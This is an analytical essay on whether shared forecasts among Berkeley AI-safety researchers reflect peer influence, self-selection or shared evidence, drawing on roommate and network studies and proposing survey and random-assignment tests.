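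Knowing what Maya thought in 2024 or following both of them for longer does not remove this problem. The analyst has to record either the traits that affect people's views or the traits that affect whom they befriend. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study of an online service in which researchers matched users on 46 characteristics, and note that some unrecorded trait could still have affected both friendship and adoption. Anyone studying Berkeley would have to guess which traits matter, and most questionnaires don't cover trust in benchmarks, which may be one of them.

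Some researchers have tried to detect influence by comparing the two directions of a friendship. In a 2007 study of obesity, Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler argued that influence is probably at work if a person's outcome follows that of the friend they named more closely than the reverse, because similarity alone should produce an equally strong association in both directions. The study of Honduran villages later made a similar comparison. Shalizi and Thomas found such an asymmetry in a simulated network with no influence. It can arise when the people named as friends differ systematically from those who name them.

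Influence can also be mistaken for the effect of a personal trait. In another of their simulations, people only imitated their neighbours, yet a lasting trait that had no effect on their choice still predicted it. If mathematicians in Berkeley mostly befriend mathematicians, a view could spread among them by conversation and later look like the conclusion anyone with mathematical training would naturally reach.

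### Students with more kinds of contact

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Facebook Friends Closer* (Hristova, Musolesi and Mascolo, 2014) analysed phone data from 74 students in two adjacent residences at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Between October 2008 and May 2009, the phones recorded who called whom, who texted whom and who came within ten metres of whom. Pairs who used more of these three channels tended to be more alike in politics, health habits, music and living arrangements.

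Influence, selection and shared evidence all predict this. Students who talk in more ways have more chances to change each other's minds. Like-minded students also have more reason to call each other. An earlier analysis of the same students found that those with the same politics spent more time together around the 2008 presidential debates. Students on the same floor and in the same year meet constantly anyway and are exposed to the same talks, posters and campus news.

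The finding is also weaker than it appears. The reported correlation with political similarity is 0.6, but the formula doesn't subtract averages as an ordinary correlation does. With as many ties as these students had, it would give roughly 0.55 even if every pair in the building had identical politics. Unconnected pairs were often politically alike too, which Hristova and colleagues attributed to the uniformity of the whole group. The evidence for music was better, since unconnected students had little in common musically. The study's "kinds" of tie were ways of communicating, whereas the worry about Berkeley concerns roles such as housemate and funder.

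### What chance assignment shows

Random assignment can ensure that people's ties don't depend on their earlier views. If a university assigns roommates at random, students cannot have chosen each other for their opinions, so any agreement that develops must come from influence or shared surroundings.

*College roommates influence each other's political ideology* (Strother, 2021) summarised a survey of more than 1,600 first-year students at two large American universities. Only 24% changed their ideological label over the year, mostly by a little. Students tended to move slightly towards their roommates' ideology, whether the roommate was more conservative or more liberal than they were. The universities matched roommates using questionnaires about their preferences and habits, so the assignment was not purely random.

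According to Times Higher Education's *Share a room and, in time, politics too*, more than three quarters of the students whose roommate had a different political alignment kept their own. Of those who changed, more than three quarters moved towards the roommate. If both figures were exactly three quarters, 19% of all these students would have moved towards the roommate and 6% away. Some of that imbalance would arise without influence, because a student at the far left of the scale can only move right, which is towards any roommate who differs from her.

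Gomez and Pietryka (2025), in *Parents, Peers and Political Participation*, used public records to see whether randomly assigned roommates voted in 2016. Roommates were about five percentage points more likely than chance would predict to both vote or both stay home, and the resemblance lasted through the 2018 elections. Gomez and Pietryka also describe an earlier study of randomly assigned roommates by David Nickerson, who asked about a wide range of topics and found that roommates significantly changed students' opinions on only two political questions. Students' opinions at the start of the year best predicted their opinions at the end.

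A study at Sciences Po, a French university whose students are unusually interested in politics, found a larger effect. *Friendship networks and political opinions* (Algan, Dalvit and colleagues, 2026; details in the 2025 draft) examined groups of about 16 students that the university formed alphabetically for a week of games and tours before the first year. The groups then dissolved. About six months later, pairs of students from the same group were 0.16 points closer on a ten-point political scale than other pairs, whose average gap was around 1.9 points. They were also 17 percentage points more likely to be friends.

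For every 100 pairs of students who shared a group, 17 extra friendships formed and the gaps shrank by 16 points in total. If friendship was the only cause, each extra friendship narrowed the gap by about 0.94 points (16/17), nearly half the average gap. The published estimate is 44%. This would be too high if students who shared a group but never became friends also influenced one another, and the draft includes lower estimates for such cases.

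Friendship had no significant effect on the gap between students whose politics differed at the outset. Students who already had similar views tended to join the same political associations after becoming friends, which kept their views similar. If ties in Berkeley work the same way, they would do more to keep like-minded researchers together than to persuade sceptics, which fits a community of several scenes with different opinions.

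Some studies find neither process. *Neither influence nor selection* is a study of American students' friendships and politics over time. The students were more likely to befriend people who lived in the same residence hall or had a similar religion or family income, but not people who shared their politics. Their friends' politics also didn't predict how their own would change.

Political identity is a demanding test of peer influence because students have often absorbed it from their families since childhood. Few people grow up with an opinion about AI timelines, so a housemate might change one more easily. But a safety researcher who has studied the question for years may be harder to influence than an eighteen-year-old. The experiments make it plausible that shared homes and offices have some effect on views in Berkeley, but they don't give a reliable estimate of its size.

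### Who came to the Bay Area, and why

The case for selection is that many people came to the Bay Area, took jobs and won grants because they were already worried about AI. In the online discussion *One hub or many*, one commenter wrote that the area's distinguishing feature is its supply of jobs at organisations close to the community. Another wrote that the people best able to run meetups elsewhere often leave because they want such jobs. A third had cared about rationality long before meeting other rationalists, and had found it exhausting to keep explaining AI risk to friends at college. People with no interest in moving were probably less likely to join the discussion.

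Two figures about these moves that circulate in the community come from a survey that CFAR, the organisation behind the rationality workshops, sent to its former participants in 2016 and updated in June 2017. CFAR had 894 alumni by then and judged that 159 of them could expect to do more good because of its work (CFAR 2017). In that group, 29% said they had moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR, compared with 7% of the other respondents.

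About half of the alumni did not respond. The figures correspond to roughly 46 people in the first group and 20 in the second, or about 15% of respondents, so the 29% is not the share of all alumni who moved. The definition of the first group also explains part of the difference between the groups. CFAR put people in the first group only if it had played a significant role in changing their path, so anyone who had moved because of CFAR was more likely to qualify. CFAR warned that enthusiasm for rationality and effective altruism might lead people both to move and to do valuable work.

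The figures show that an organisation influenced where people live, but they don't show that it influenced what people believe. CFAR's interviews are more informative about beliefs. CFAR profiled 22 alumni, 12 of them for their work on AI safety. All 12 had known about the subject before attending a workshop, and it was already a major focus for eight of them. CFAR left out five people whose paths it seemed not to have affected much, and some of them may have been just as committed beforehand. However, the interviews did not record anyone's timelines, and people can know about AI risk without expecting AGI soon.

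Selection can also create overlapping ties. A researcher who already shared a funder's concerns could win a grant, which could help her get a desk at the Lightcone Offices, and she could then move in with someone who worked at the next desk. She would agree with her funder, her colleagues and her housemate even though none of them had changed their minds.

Departures have a similar effect. If six of ten researchers in an office have short timelines and two of the other four move away, the share with short timelines rises from 60% to 75%. Some of the people who told Oliver Habryka that they thought more clearly outside Berkeley may have held the minority view when they left.

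Selection cannot explain why people already in the community changed their minds. Ajeya Cotra's timelines became much shorter after she was an established forecaster, and MIRI's leaders had shortened theirs years earlier. Either other people or new evidence must have changed their views.

### What a shift in timelines would imply

Cotra mostly credited test results, which anyone could respond to once they were public. If shared evidence explains most of the shift in views in Berkeley, the views of people with few ties to the community should have shifted too.

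The obvious test is to compare shifts in the community's beliefs during 2025 and 2026 with shifts on forecasting platforms, among superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and among AI researchers elsewhere. The main surveys of the community and of AI researchers do not allow this comparison because they asked different questions in different years. A proper comparison would ask the same people, inside and outside the community, the same question on the same dates.

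If Berkeley researchers and superforecasters both moved their forecast dates three years earlier after the same model releases, that would favour shared evidence, since influence within Berkeley would not be needed to explain the change. Such influence could still explain why Berkeley's dates were earlier to begin with. The comparison also requires superforecasters who form their views independently of Berkeley, because a forecaster in London who reads Cotra and Kokotajlo every month may be following Berkeley's views.

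A shift in views is harder to interpret when it happens in Berkeley first. Researchers there run many of the tests and have friends at the AI companies, so they may learn of results before publication. If outsiders make the same shift once the results are public, the Berkeley researchers probably had good information early. If outsiders never do, or if the Berkeley researchers later return to their old views, the first shift looks more like people reacting to one another. News passed on privately by a friend still counts as influence, because it came through a personal tie, but it is a better reason to change one's mind than the friend's opinion alone.

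A larger shift need not mean that the community overreacted, because the same evidence moves a probability by different amounts depending on where it started. Suppose a test result is twice as likely if AGI will arrive by 2035 as it is if AGI will take longer. The result should double everyone's odds of arrival by 2035. Someone who began at 50% would move up 17 points to 67%, while someone who began at 5% would move up fewer than 5 points, to about 9.5%, even though both responded to the evidence in the same way. Someone who went from 50% to 80% would have quadrupled her odds, as though she had counted the result twice. Analysts should therefore compare changes in odds rather than in percentage points, and take similar care with changes in forecast dates.

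### Whether strategy follows ties more closely

New models regularly provide evidence about timelines, but much less about whether safety researchers should work at AI companies or campaign for a pause. Shared evidence should therefore produce less agreement on strategy than on timelines. If people nevertheless agreed with their friends and colleagues more on strategy than on timelines, influence or selection would have to explain it.

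Selection is an especially plausible explanation here, because people often choose jobs that fit their views on strategy. Someone who thinks that working inside AI companies is harmful is unlikely to apply to Anthropic, and someone who opposes a pause is unlikely to join a group that campaigns for one. Colleagues are therefore almost certain to agree on strategy, whether or not they influence each other. Agreement among housemates with different employers would be better evidence of influence, especially if they met by renting rooms in the same cheap house.

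There are hints in both directions. Descriptions of the MIRI and Constellation scenes associate each with a typical strategy, and interviews in Berkeley suggest that people are more reluctant to criticize friends' employers than to share forecasts. But *Peer Effects with Random Assignment*, a study of roommates at Dartmouth College, found that roommates affected how hard students worked and whether they joined a fraternity or sorority, and which one, but not their choice of major. Choosing where to work on AI safety may be more like choosing a major than choosing a fraternity or sorority, though for many people in Berkeley it is partly both. No survey has yet compared strategies, timelines and ties among the same Bay Area researchers.

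### How the three explanations combine

One of these processes often starts another. *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* describes how a few friends from Vancouver spent several months in the Bay Area in 2013, came home enthusiastic, and persuaded others, including the writer, to attend CFAR workshops. The others were influenced by friends before they had contact with the Bay Area. If any of them later moved there, an analyst who began observing them on arrival would have recorded that influence as selection.

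Ties also affect what evidence people see. A researcher might move to Berkeley because she is somewhat worried about AI, befriend people who test new models, and hear about surprising results from them at dinner. Her timelines shorten, and she then takes a job with one of the friends. Her initial worry, the friendships and the results may each have been necessary for her timelines to change, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the change each one caused. An analyst can still ask a narrower question, such as how much her view would have changed if she had shared an office with different people.

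### Tests that could be run

The simplest test would be to survey people before and after they move to Berkeley. Organisers of fellowships could ask every applicant for their timelines, their view of alignment difficulty and their preferred strategy, then ask again after six months and after two years. For example, those who came to Berkeley might shift their average forecast from 2036 to 2032, while applicants who stayed away shifted theirs from 2037 to 2034. The extra year would be an estimate of Berkeley's effect, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

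That condition is doubtful if the organisers accepted the most worried applicants. People who were accepted but could not come would be a better comparison. The Vancouver writer thought that many Canadians had not moved because permanent residence in the United States was hard to get, so immigration rules may already have created such a group.

Shared housing offers a simple way to check for selection. Shalizi and Thomas describe comparing a person's actual contacts with people who should be just as similar to that person but cannot have influenced them. In Berkeley, future housemates could serve as the comparison. If people resemble next year's housemates as closely as their current ones, selection probably explains the resemblance. If they resemble their current housemates more, living together may have contributed, although housemates who have stayed for years may also be the ones who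 got on best from the start.

Random assignment would provide stronger evidence still. Fellowships and shared offices already have to decide who sits where, so they could draw lots for desks or discussion groups after choosing their fellows. Random seating removes selection but not shared surroundings, because everyone in one office may hear the same visiting speaker. *An Assessment of Health Behavior Peer Effects in Peking University Dormitories* notes that other roommate studies address this problem by using traits measured before the assignment. In a fellowship, the analyst would check whether a fellow moves towards what their deskmate believed on arrival. A speaker might change both their minds, but would have no reason to steer one towards the other's old opinion.

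One cohort would probably be too small. With 100 fellows in ten offices of ten, 450 pairs would share an office and 4,500 would not. If their opinions varied as much as those at Sciences Po, and sharing an office had an effect of the same size, that effect would be only about twice its standard error, even on the generous assumption that every pair is independent. Organisers would need to pool several cohorts and admit some people with long timelines, because fellows who all arrive with the same view have little room to converge.

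The easiest change is to record estimates before discussion. Workshop participants could privately write down a date, a probability and their main reason before reading any memos, then do so again when they leave. At the 2026 summit, this would have settled the argument over whether the organisers' memos had affected the poll. Organisers could also show everyone else's first answers to a random half of the participants and only the arguments to the other half, which would help to separate deference from persuasion.

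Even first answers would not be fully independent if the participants had shared an office for years. The records would also be sensitive, because in a field this small, an employer, a housing arrangement and an unusual forecast could together identify someone. An outside research group could hold the data and publish only averages. It would also have to keep the answers from funders and managers, or participants might give the estimates they thought their employer wanted.
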